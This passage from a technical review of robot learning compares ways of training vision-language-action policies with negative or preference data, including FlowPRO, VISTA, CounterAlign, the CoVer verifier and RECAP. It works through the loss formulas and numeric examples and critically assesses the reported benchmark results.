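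DPO probably did poorly because of its training examples as well as its loss. Xia and colleagues created the bad actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions, and they attribute the low score to the absence of real mistakes. A trained robot seldom fails by making random movements, so labeling them as wrong prevents few failures.

Some of the advantage over DAgger may also come from the reference policy rather than the labels. In another test, the policies trained on scenes with changed positions, backgrounds or textures and were then tested on the original tasks. DAgger's success rate fell to 30.7%, from 39.3% for the starting policy, while KTO stayed at 39.3% and the full method reached 45.3%. KTO and the full method both keep the policy close to the reference policy, which protects old skills, but DAgger did not. A comparison with behavior cloning that also stays close to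 the reference policy would show how much the undesirable labels add.

### Rewinding the robot

FlowPRO restores the pairs by taking the robot back to the moment before its mistake. When the policy makes an error, the operator does three things:

1. Rewind. The arm returns to an earlier position, just before the error began. The motion from there to the interruption becomes the worse half of the pair.
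2. Restore. A virtual reality headset shows the camera image from that moment, and the operator puts the objects back by hand.
3. Correct. The operator steers the arm through the task from there, which gives the better half.

The method covers only mistakes that a person can undo, such as moving a cosmetics container from its place on the table, and not ones like breaking a glass.

The two halves still share only their first state. To get pairs for later states, Wu and colleagues generate the missing action. From a point on the failed path, a program draws a smooth curve to the closest point on the corrected path. It then produces a chunk of 50 commands, or one second of motion, in which the first 35 follow the curve and the last 15 follow the person's movement. This chunk is the better action, and the policy's actual motion from the same point is the worse one. The program skips starting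 points in the last second of the failed path because the robot may be about to hit something there, and the curve could pass through an obstacle such as the wall of a USB socket.

The corrected path has no known worse action, so Wu and colleagues use the person's action for both halves of the pair. The upward and downward pushes then cancel, which leaves mainly imitation. Wu and colleagues treat the original demonstrations the same way.

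The curves also add positive data. They show how to recover from positions the policy reached, in more detail than the person demonstrated. A method without negative labels could also train on them.

To keep the better and worse actions from becoming unlikely together, Wu and colleagues add a term from a language-model method called Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO):

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{A \in \{A^w, A^l\}} \big[\log \sigma(r_\theta(A)) + \log \sigma(-r_\theta(A))\big]$$

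This proximal regularizer is smallest when an action's implicit reward is zero, meaning that the policy is as likely as the reference to produce it. It grows when the reward moves in either direction. Applied to the earlier example, it separates the two outcomes that DPO can't tell apart:

| Reward of the better action | Reward of the worse action | DPO loss | DPO loss plus regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
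| +2 | −3 | 0.0067 | 2.68 |
| −3 | −8 | 0.0067 | 5.56 |
| +0.76 | −0.76 | 0.20 | 1.73 |

The last row shows the lowest total possible if training could set the two rewards freely. DPO alone has no such minimum because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards widens. With the regularizer, the minimum is at a modest gap, with the two rewards on opposite sides of the reference.

In the language-model version, a third term covers the answers outside the pair. Wu and colleagues drop it because a continuous policy gives any two exact motions a combined probability of zero, which makes the term vanish. The full FlowPRO loss also includes ordinary imitation of the better action, with three times the weight of the preference terms.

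### Which parts of the loss matter

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of this loss on a packing task in which two arms each insert a cosmetics container into a narrow slot. The starting policy was trained on 773 demonstrations, and one further round of training added 40 pairs. The table shows success rates over 100 attempts per condition. In the unfamiliar condition, the objects were in areas the demonstrations did not cover.

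| Training loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (pairs, regularizer, imitation) | 94% | 91% |
| Without the imitation term | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation of the better actions only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO plus imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |

Plain DPO almost destroyed a working policy, leaving it unable to perform either action in the training pairs. The implicit reward of the better action stayed above that of the worse action throughout training, so the pairs were still ranked correctly. But the better action's reward fell to around −100, which at $\beta = 3.5$ means that the flow-matching error on that action had risen by about 57.

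Adding imitation prevented the collapse, but success was still three points lower than with imitation alone in familiar positions and five points lower in unfamiliar ones. Differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that the negative examples helped. The reward of the better action stayed high, while the reward of the worse one kept falling without limit. Training on negative examples without limiting this fall can therefore fail to improve the results or, as with plain DPO, make them much worse.

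With the regularizer, the full method scores four points higher than the imitation-only version in familiar positions, which is within the range of chance, and 16 points higher in unfamiliar positions, which is outside it. Both versions learn from the same better actions, so extra positive data can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute it to training the policy to move away from nearby failures, which matters more where the policy has no demonstrations to follow.

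The test doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples, however, because the full method has both the pairs and the regularizer, and the imitation-only version has neither. Nobody tested imitation with the regularizer but without the contrast between actions. The regularizer keeps the policy close to its reference, which may have protected skills that imitating 40 corrections would otherwise have damaged. The result also comes from one task. In a larger comparison over four tasks, the full method outperformed DAgger, TPO and advantage conditioning.

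### Imitating the bad actions under a label

*Meituan-Robotics-0* collects nearly the same kind of pair but trains on it differently. In its Rollback procedure, the operator pauses the robot near a failure, selects an earlier recorded state, and returns the arm to that state by reversing its past actions. The operator then demonstrates a replacement for the policy's original segment, and the system keeps both.

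CFG-DAgger trains a single policy to imitate both the better and the worse action in each pair, with an extra input that marks each example as good or bad. The training loss has no term that makes an action less likely. For some examples the extra input is left empty, so the policy also learns to act without a label. When the robot is running, the program computes a "good" and a "bad" prediction and amplifies the difference between them, much as Counterfactual Action Guidance does with predictions made with and without an instruction.

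Every prediction has a recorded motion as its target, so ever larger errors on the bad actions can't lower the training loss. The risk comes during execution instead, when too much exaggeration could carry the arm past the good motion into one that nobody recorded.

The Meituan team tested the method on plugging in an Ethernet cable, where the robot has to grasp the cable, pass it from one arm to the other and insert the connector. The robot succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, more than with human-gated DAgger or a method based on estimated advantages, both using the same Rollback data. The average progress score, in which each stage counts for a third, was 0.90, so in all nine failures the robot must have grasped and passed the cable but failed to insert it. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

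### Making pairs from existing demonstrations

*Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs entirely from existing demonstrations instead of robot failures. Its method, VISTA, addresses actions that depend too little on what the camera currently shows, which is a different fault from the vision shortcut.

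The researchers measured how much the policy's actions depend on the image by comparing its action probabilities for a clear image with those for a heavily distorted one. Across 100 attempts on LIBERO-Spatial, the image had more influence in successful attempts than in failed ones. This correlation doesn't establish that weak image influence causes failure, because a failure could itself produce unfamiliar views to which the policy responds weakly.

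Finding an action that is clearly wrong for a given image is difficult, since several motions may work. VISTA reduces this ambiguity by using a tracking program to follow points through the next frames of a demonstration and draw up to 16 of their paths onto the current frame. The paths show how the robot and the objects will move, so they largely determine the correct action chunk. The worse action in each pair is the chunk that belongs to another image in the same training batch.

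The examples in a batch are paired, and each one uses the other's correct action as its worse action. If image 1 goes with action 1 and image 2 with action 2, each action is the better choice for one image and the worse choice for the other. A policy that responded to both images the same way would gain on one example exactly what it lost on the other, so its average DPO loss could not fall below 0.69, the value for random guessing, unless the prompts revealed the correct action. This pairing also limits the drift that ruined plain DPO on the packing task, because making an action unlikely everywhere would raise the loss on the example in which it is correct.

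The images have no lines on them at test time, so a last stage transfers what the policy has learned to a copy that takes ordinary images and instructions as input. The copy trains by imitation while also learning to match the internal representations that the frozen first policy computes from the images with lines.

The gains are modest:

| Benchmark | Policy | Standard training | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
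| LIBERO, average success | OpenVLA with 8-step chunks | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| CALVIN, tasks completed in a row (of 5) | OpenVLA | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| CALVIN, tasks completed in a row (of 5) | OpenVLA-OFT | 3.87 | 4.02 |

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which the policy trains in three environments and then follows chains of five instructions in a fourth. The improvement on LIBERO is probably real, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 1.3 points with 2,000 attempts per policy, but it is far smaller than the gain Kim and colleagues achieved by changing how OpenVLA produces its actions.

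Chen and colleagues also compared VISTA with two simpler methods on LIBERO-Spatial. One mixed the images with lines into ordinary imitation. The other used DPO on those images and then ordinary imitation, without matching the internal representations. VISTA scored highest, DPO followed by imitation came second, and the mixture came last. This order is consistent with a benefit from the worse actions, but the mixture also had one stage of training where the DPO method had two. Training a policy to follow the lines by imitation first, and then putting it through the same last stage as VISTA, would test whether the worse actions were needed.

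## Contrastive training with mismatched instructions

VISTA takes its worse actions from other images in the training data. Swapping the instructions can also turn successful demonstrations into negative examples, for instance by pairing a motion toward the mug with the command "pick up the bowl".

Contrastive training uses mismatched instructions to teach a model to score how well an image, an instruction and a motion fit together. A robot can use the score to choose among candidate motions, or the score can serve as a reward for training a policy.

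### The InfoNCE loss

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Take a batch of $B$ demonstrations, and let $s_{ij}$ be the model's score for the image and instruction of demonstration $i$ combined with the motion of demonstration $j$. The loss for demonstration $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Suppose a table holds a mug, a bowl and a spoon, and the batch has one demonstration of picking up each. For the instruction "pick up the mug", the model might give these scores:

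| Motion | Score | Share after softmax | Change in score from one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the mug | 2 | 66.5% | +0.335 |
| Toward the bowl | 1 | 24.5% | −0.245 |
| Toward the spoon | 0 | 9.0% | −0.090 |

The loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. Training lowers the score of the bowl motion most, because it has the highest score of the incorrect motions. Many versions of the loss also hold the motion fixed and compare the three instructions.

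A model that ignored the instruction would give the same three scores for all three commands, and its average loss could not fall below ln 3, or 1.10. Ordinary cloning on the same three demonstrations already imposes this penalty at the start of the task. Mismatched instructions can add the penalty in a scene with only one recorded task, where cloning lacks it.

Whether mismatched examples teach the model to use the instruction depends on how the program builds them. If the three demonstrations come from three different kitchens, the model can match each motion to its image and ignore the words, which is the vision shortcut again. Changing only the instruction, while keeping the image and the motion, prevents this. But the model could still learn which instructions belong to which scene without using the motion. The checker that Yang and colleagues trained to block impossible commands took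 a similar shortcut by learning to recognize the scene.

### Sampled negatives in Implicit Behavioral Cloning

Robot researchers used this loss before VLAs existed. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to assign low energy to the expert's action for a given observation and high energy to other actions. To act, the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy. The loss is InfoNCE with the negated energy as the score. The negative examples are other actions for the same observation, either drawn at random or generated from the current model.

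A program picks these negatives without checking their consequences, so they contain no information about harm and may include a good alternative grasp. Their purpose is to estimate the constant that makes the action probabilities sum to one. Florence and colleagues therefore describe the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the expert's action. This is the cloning loss, so a method can use thousands of negative examples and still be behavior cloning.

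In the first experiments, the method succeeded 100% of the time on a simulated block-pushing task with image inputs, compared with 87% for regression. On a task of sweeping particles into a goal zone, the best version of the method scored 82.6%, compared with 75.6% for the best version of regression.

In *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) showed that the loss approximates the log-likelihood only if the negatives are spread evenly over all possible actions, which becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions. They argue that with other negatives, the loss instead maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between observations and actions. They also found that the original program used an incorrect formula to add noise during sampling, and that this formula worked better than the correct one.

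*Diffusion Policy* (2023) attributes the unstable training of its energy-based baseline to inaccurate negative sampling. The baseline's success rate swung between saved versions, so choosing one for a real robot would have required testing many of them. On RoboMimic's Square task with images, its best version succeeded 3% of the time, while the diffusion policies reached at least 98%. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with RoboMimic averages of about 22% for Implicit Behavioral Cloning and 91.2% for Diffusion Policy. To improve the sampling, *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) proposes drawing the negatives from a second learned model. Diffusion policies imitate the same expert actions without negatives and have so far been more reliable.

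### When a mismatch is correct

Swapping instructions between demonstrations can create false negatives, which are actions labeled as wrong for an instruction they fit. For example, "put the mug in the sink" and "put the mug on the shelf" both begin with reaching for the mug, so the reach from one demonstration is also correct for the other instruction.

If two of the motions in the three-item example are identical, the model must give them equal scores. The correct motion then can't get more than half of the total, so the loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Training keeps lowering the score of a motion that the instruction allows.

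According to *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025), false negatives make the model discard meaning the examples share and learn more slowly. Researchers can remove suspected false negatives or count them as matches. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that false negatives become likely in large batches and narrow domains. Robot data often have both. If one random pairing in a thousand happens to be correct, each example in a batch of 32,768 has about 33 false negatives.

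### Positive-unlabeled learning

Another remedy is to leave doubtful pairs unlabeled. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on known matches and unlabeled pairs that include both matches and mismatches.

Let $\pi_p$ be the share of matches in the unlabeled pile. Let $R_u^-$ be the classifier's average loss on the pile if every pair in it counts as a mismatch, and let $R_p^-$ be the same for the known matches. The pile is a mixture, so the part of its loss that comes from true mismatches is what remains after subtracting the matches:

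$$(1-\pi_p)\,R_n^- = R_u^- - \pi_p R_p^-$$

Suppose 30% of the unlabeled pile are matches, $R_u^-$ is 0.41 and $R_p^-$ is 0.90. The matches contribute 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 to $R_u^-$, so the true mismatches contribute 0.41 − 0.27 = 0.14. Adding the ordinary loss on known matches, $\pi_p R_p^+$, estimates the classifier's total loss without requiring any labeled mismatches.

A large network can break this estimate by memorizing the pile. If it learns to call every unlabeled pair a mismatch, $R_u^-$ may fall to 0.05 while $R_p^-$ rises to 0.95. The difference is then 0.05 − 0.285 = −0.235, which is impossible for a real loss, yet training continues to reduce it. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore set a floor at zero:

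$$\tilde R = \pi_p R_p^+ + \max\{0,\; R_u^- - \pi_p R_p^-\}$$

When the difference becomes negative in a batch, their program takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorization. They tested this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The loss on new digits rose late in training without the floor, but with it the loss stayed low and ended below that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

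The method requires $\pi_p$, which Kiryo and colleagues assume is given. It also assumes that the unlabeled matches resemble the labeled ones. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) is aimed at unlabeled data in which the classes are very unequal in size and some matches are hard to tell from mismatches. Robot motions that differ by a centimeter could easily be this hard to tell apart.

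### How CounterAlign works

CounterAlign, published in August 2026, combines these ideas. It begins with a π0.5 model and a set of successful demonstrations, and it collects no new robot attempts. Kondoh and colleagues first build three kinds of altered examples:

1. **Swapped instruction.** The image and motion stay the same, and the instruction comes from another demonstration. The example counts as a mismatch.
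2. **Swapped motion.** The image and instruction stay the same, and the motion comes from elsewhere in the data. This also counts as a mismatch.
3. **Both swapped.** The new instruction comes from a task with similar images, and the new motion comes from a demonstration of that task in which the arm was in a similar pose. In a scene with a mug and a bowl, this could produce "pick up the bowl" with a proper bowl motion, so the example stays unlabeled.

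Similarity thresholds reduce the number of false negatives, which are examples labeled as mismatches even though the motion fits the new instruction. A program searches the new instruction's demonstrations for the moment most similar to the recorded one in image and motion, then multiplies the two similarities. If the product is above an upper threshold, as it should be when two tasks begin with the same reach, the example does not count as a mismatch. If the product is below a lower threshold, the program discards the example as too easy. Swapped motions must also fall within a middle range of similarity.

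(The formula for motions has an odd property. It multiplies the cosine similarities of all time steps, and an even number of −1s multiply to +1, so an exactly reversed motion can count as identical.)

Two discriminators then learn from the data. The relabeling discriminator separates demonstrations from mismatches and handles the unlabeled examples with the non-negative method. An extra term discourages scores very close to 0 or 1, which would make a poor reward. The adversarial discriminator separates the expert's motion from the current policy's motion for the same image and instruction. It reacts to small deviations in the motion, whereas the relabeling discriminator should react mainly to whether the motion fits the instruction.

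The reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two scores:

$$r = (1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}} + w \log D_{\text{rel}}$$

With $w = 0.5$ and an adversarial score of 0.5, a motion that the relabeling discriminator rates at 0.9 gets a reward of −0.40. A motion rated at 0.1 gets −1.50.

A critic, a network that predicts future reward, then learns from the demonstrations through offline reinforcement learning, meaning that the robot collects no new experience. The critic estimates $Q$, the total reward expected after a particular motion, and $V$, the total expected from the situation in general. The advantage is $Q - V$. The critic also trains on swapped instructions above the upper threshold, which are probably still correct. It can't use swapped motions, because there is no recording of what would have happened next.

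Finally, the policy trains on the demonstrations with a weighted flow-matching loss:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta(Q-V)}\,\big\|v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o,\ell)-(A-\epsilon)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Training alternates between the discriminators, the critic and the policy.

### Why the weights stay positive

With $\beta = 1$, an expert action with an advantage of +0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with an advantage of −2 gets 0.14. The weight is never negative, so the mismatched examples affect the policy only through the reward and never push it directly away from an action.

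Kondoh and colleagues deliberately avoided negative weights, which would push the policy away from a recorded action and possibly toward motions that the data don't cover. A robot that keeps collecting new attempts could discover and correct this, but a policy trained on a fixed dataset can't. The collapse of plain DPO in the FlowPRO experiments fits this concern. A negative term can help, however, when new data keep arriving. In *DiffusionNFT* (2025), a method for training diffusion models online, removing the negative part of the loss made rewards collapse almost immediately.

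Positive weights also limit what a policy can learn from mismatched instructions. The method is derived from a formula for the best policy that stays close to the expert. The exact formula divides each weight by its average over the expert's possible actions in that situation. With this division, if the expert always did the same thing in the same situation, every weight would equal 1 and the method would become ordinary cloning. Kondoh and colleagues leave out the division because they can't estimate the average reliably. As a result, the weights also make some moments of a demonstration count more than others. This may account for much of the method's effect, since a dataset rarely contains several expert actions for the same situation.

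In example trajectories, the learned advantages were low at the beginning and end of an episode, for instance when the hand lifted away after placing an object. Giving unimportant moments less weight may help by itself, much as giving critical moments more weight did in experiments by Ciftci and colleagues. The low values at the beginning are more puzzling, because the image is most ambiguous then and the instruction matters most.

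### Results on LIBERO-PRO and a real robot

The table shows average success rates, in percent, across the four LIBERO-PRO suites, with 100 attempts per suite for each change. Both policies start from π0.5.

| Change | Behavior cloning | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | 26.8 | 40.8 |
| Different task | 24.8 | 41.0 |
| Instruction reworded, same task | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Object's appearance | 86.0 | 81.0 |

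CounterAlign did much better when the robot needed a new motion. The largest increase in success rate was on LIBERO-Object with moved objects, from 19% to 51%. On LIBERO-Long with moved objects, the rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

There is no clear gain for the other two changes, rewording and changed appearance, where a memorized motion usually still works. Rewording left little room for improvement, and the difference of about two points could be chance. The five-point drop for changed appearance is nearly twice the typical chance variation, so it may be real.

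Scores on this benchmark are informative only when compared within one set of experiments. Zhou and colleagues measured 1% for π0.5 on different tasks, compared with 24.8% here. Yang and colleagues list X-VLA at 6.8%, also on different tasks, but it scored 16.8% in the CounterAlign tests.

The real robot was a two-armed TX-G2. Each of four tasks had four to six steps, such as picking up a spoon and placing it in a bowl. The robot made 10 attempts per task with the target objects shifted or turned, including two attempts with shifts beyond anything in the training data. The table shows the percentage of steps completed.

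| Task | Behavior cloning | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Move cutlery between bowls | 5 | 20 |
| Stack bowls | 48 | 53 |
| Put clothes in a basket | 80 | 93 |
| Put dishes in a rack | 60 | 85 |

CounterAlign did better on all four tasks, but with only 10 attempts per task, the results could owe a lot to chance. The test varied the objects' positions but not the commands, so it provides evidence of more robust movement but little evidence about instruction following.

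In 1,000 trials on CALVIN, the average number of tasks completed in a row rose only from 3.93 to 4.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that CALVIN's data already contain enough variety. CALVIN has about 41,800 time steps per task, compared with 6,800 for LIBERO, and covers more diverse situations. If they are right, varied correct examples can provide much of the same benefit as mismatched instructions.

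### How much the mismatches contribute

Kondoh and colleagues also trained versions of CounterAlign with some parts missing. The success rates below, in percent, are averages over new positions and different tasks, the two changes that require a new motion.

| Training method | New positions | Different task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 26.8 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, no altered examples | 37.5 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
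| + mismatched examples | 38.8 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| + term against extreme scores | 41.0 | 35.8 | 38.4 |
| + unlabeled examples | 37.5 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| + swapped instructions for the critic (full method) | 40.8 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| + altered examples for the policy itself | 40.5 | 36.3 | 38.4 |

The full method scores 15.1 points higher than behavior cloning. More than half of that gain, 8.6 points, appears before the training includes any examples with mismatched instructions.

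Offline reinforcement learning alone accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on new positions but only 40% on different tasks, where the altered examples and related changes add almost ten points, about three times the typical chance difference. Mismatched instructions should help on different tasks because the robot has to follow new words, but mismatches alone added just half a point. Most of the improvement came when Kondoh and colleagues added the term that discourages extreme scores and then the unlabeled examples, so the mismatches labeled as wrong explain only part of it. The individual steps of one to three points are too small to rank with confidence.

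The version without altered examples also has a negative signal, because its adversarial discriminator treats the policy's own motions as negatives. To measure how much any negative signal helps, an experiment would need a version that weights the demonstrations without using negatives, for example by giving less weight to the first and last seconds of each episode. The published comparison doesn't include such a version.

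CounterAlign also takes more hardware to train than cloning. It trains about 12.7 billion parameters instead of 3.4 billion, because of the discriminators and the critic, and needs at least five Nvidia H200 processors instead of one. Training on eight of them took 28 hours for LIBERO and 96 hours for the real robot. The extra networks are needed only during training, so the robot runs a policy the same size as a cloned one.

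### Ranking candidate motions while the robot runs

A contrastive model can also help without changing the policy. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier called CoVer that scores candidate motions, and the robot executes the one with the highest score.

CoVer encodes the image and instruction as one vector, and the motion and the robot's recent movements as another. The score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The verifier has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on BridgeData V2 with InfoNCE in both directions. Before training, a language model added 16 rewordings of each instruction. The negatives are the other motions in the batch of 32,768.

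Kondoh and colleagues object that many of these negatives can be false negatives. But in smaller tests, the verifier got better at finding the correct motion as the batch grew from 2,048 to 8,192, so the benefit of more negatives outweighed any such harm at those sizes. Random batches also have the weakness described above, since most negatives come from different scenes and the image alone can often rule them out.

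On the robot, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before the task starts, GPT-4o looks at the scene and writes eight rewordings of the user's instruction.
2. The policy generates five action chunks for each rewording, or 40 in all.
3. CoVer scores every chunk against the user's original instruction.
4. The robot picks the rewording with the best average score and executes its highest-scoring chunk.

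Kwok and colleagues compared this with training the policy on the same reworded instructions. They tested on SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for policies trained on real-robot data, and used deliberately awkward commands such as "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter." The table shows success rates in percent.

| Policy | Familiar scenes | Scenes with new objects |
|---|---|---|
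| π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions, with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

In the direct comparison, the verifier scores 13.0 points higher in familiar scenes and 12.3 points higher in scenes with new objects. The published summary gives 22% and 13%, but those figures match the gain from adding CoVer to the policy already trained on rewordings. Combining the two approaches also helps, mainly in familiar scenes.

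The researchers estimate that training π0 and CoVer together also took less computation, about 30% of what was needed to train π0 on the reworded data. But the robot then needs more computation for every decision. With the newer π0.5, generating one chunk took 56 milliseconds, while generating and scoring 32 took 873. Scoring took only 8 of those milliseconds, and generating the candidates took nearly all the rest.

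The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss, because CoVer's robot also had 40 candidates to choose from and GPT-4o had added useful details from the image. In one test, the target was a Red Bull can, which is blue, but policies often grasped a red Coca-Cola can instead. Several of GPT-4o's rewordings mentioned a "blue can". Success rose from 6% to 51% with CoVer, but fell to 1% with a random rewording that didn't mention the color. Good selection does matter, since RoboMonkey, an older verifier with 7 billion parameters, reduced π0's average success in familiar scenes to 7.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute this partly to its training on motions from OpenVLA, which differ from π0's. A fairer test of the negatives would let a scorer trained only on correct examples choose from the same 40 candidates.

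Other verifiers use different negatives. *E-TTS* (2026) trains its verifier on pairs of motions generated by the policy and labels the one closer to the expert's motion as better. The policy's own mistakes are more realistic than motions from other scenes, but distance from the expert is a poor measure of how much damage a mistake does. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) matches motions to instructions with the same two-way InfoNCE loss as CoVer.

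When CoVer was tested on separating correct motions from random ones, about 77% of the motions it accepted were correct, and it missed 22% of the correct ones. Near misses would probably be harder to detect than random motions. Despite these errors, CoVer raised success rates on a real WidowX arm by 30 and 60 percentage points on two tasks with cans and bottles.

A verifier can only choose among the actions the policy generates. On PolaRiS, a harder simulated benchmark, Kwok and colleagues combined CoVer with π0.5 and made 150 attempts at each of three tasks. Success at scrubbing a pan rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. Success at stacking blocks rose only from 0% to 0.7%, probably because the policy almost never generated a workable sequence of motions.

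## Training on robot attempts scored as good or bad

Training on the robot's own attempts changes the policy itself, unlike ranking motions with a verifier. It also needs no matched pairs or swapped instructions. A person or program only has to grade each attempt, usually as a success or a failure. As with TPO, the difficulty is that one grade covers hundreds of actions, and often only a few of them caused the result.

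### Which action caused the failure

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a coaster. It grasps the mug well, carries it halfway and drops it. If training labels every action in the attempt a failure, the policy learns to avoid the good grasp as well as the drop. Conversely, if the robot fumbles the mug but recovers and finishes the task, labeling every action a success reinforces the fumble too.

Some of these errors average out over many attempts. Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time after a good grasp and 20% of the time after a poor one. If success is labeled +1 and failure −1, the average label is +0.4 for good grasps and −0.6 for poor ones. Training would eventually favor the good grasp, but three in ten examples of it would train the robot against it, and each example on a real robot requires another attempt.

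Researchers call this problem credit assignment. It is harder when a mistake's effect appears only later. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a company post about a robot that makes coffee, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. If the robot picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle, it may struggle to insert it into the machine, even though the mistake was in the earlier grasp.

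### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the company's method, RECAP, in detail. It trains a VLA in six steps:

1. The policy learns a task from demonstrations and then attempts it on the robot. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the images and the instruction how many time steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as having a very large number remaining.
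3. A program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage.
4. The program labels actions above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as extra text in its input.
6. When the robot is working, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

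The value $V$ is the expected number of remaining steps with a minus sign. Leaving aside rescaling and the end of the attempt, the advantage compares the prediction now with the prediction 50 steps (one second) later:

$$A_t = V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t) - 50$$

Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps before the robot grasps the mug and 330 steps one second later. The grasp has an advantage of −330 + 400 − 50 = +20, because the prediction fell by 70 steps in a second that took 50. If the robot then drops the mug and the prediction rises to 600, the advantage is −600 + 330 − 50 = −320. The good grasp can keep its positive label even though the attempt failed, because in other attempts a robot holding the mug usually finished soon. The bad grasp of the portafilter can also get a negative advantage, but only if the cameras show the wrong angle and enough earlier attempts with that angle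 went badly.

Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered this share to about 10% because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. Many actions labeled negative were therefore acceptable but slower than the best ones.

### Why the robot still imitates its bad actions

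The RECAP loss has two terms, and both are ordinary cloning:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(A \mid o,\ell) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(A \mid o,\ell,I)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the label and $\alpha$ is a weight. In practice, the program removes the label from 30% of the examples. As in CFG-DAgger, no term lowers the probability of a bad action. The policy learns to reproduce such an action after the words "Advantage: negative", which nobody gives the policy when the robot is in use.

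Suppose the robot grasped gently in 30% of its attempts and hastily in 70%, and gentle grasps make up 60% of the positive examples. An ideal policy would then behave as follows:

| Policy | Gentle grasp | Hasty grasp |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 30% | 70% |
| "Advantage: positive" | 60% | 40% |
| "Advantage: positive", with guidance of strength 2 | 84% | 16% |

If the network could fit the data perfectly, cloning only the positive examples would also give 60% and 40%, so the negative examples would add nothing to the second row. They can help a real network because it uses the same weights for both labels, so it learns about scenes and motions from every example. Physical Intelligence gives a similar reason for keeping them, that models generalize best from a lot of data.

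The last row uses the bad data more directly. Guidance multiplies each unlabeled probability by a ratio, raised to the power of the guidance strength:

$$\hat\pi(A) \propto \pi(A)\left(\frac{\pi(A \mid I)}{\pi(A)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Hasty grasps are rarer among the positive examples than in the data as a whole, so a higher $\beta$ makes them less likely. Amin and colleagues sometimes set $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5, but their standard tests used 1, as in the second row. High values could make the robot's motions too aggressive.

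### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that made double espressos, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit, such as 200 seconds for an espresso or 500 seconds for a button-up shirt.

With RECAP, the robot completed more than twice as many espressos and button-up shirts per hour as it did with the same model after training on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often on these tasks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the shirts, and it once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

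These gains come from a mixture of new attempts, human corrections and labels. The test with T-shirts and shorts used no corrections, and after two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robot folded about 50% more items per hour. Even in that test, the new attempts contained both good and bad actions, and no policy was trained on only the good ones for comparison.

Two other methods learned from the same robot data and did much worse than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts. One was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates bad actions with a smaller weight, much like the weighted update in CounterAlign. The other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This suggests that labeling bad actions works better than discounting them, but the comparison wasn't equal because only RECAP's model had used advantage labels in pretraining.

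In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues describe this as learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether scored attempts alone removed the mistake.

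### DLS: locating the failure in a simulated copy

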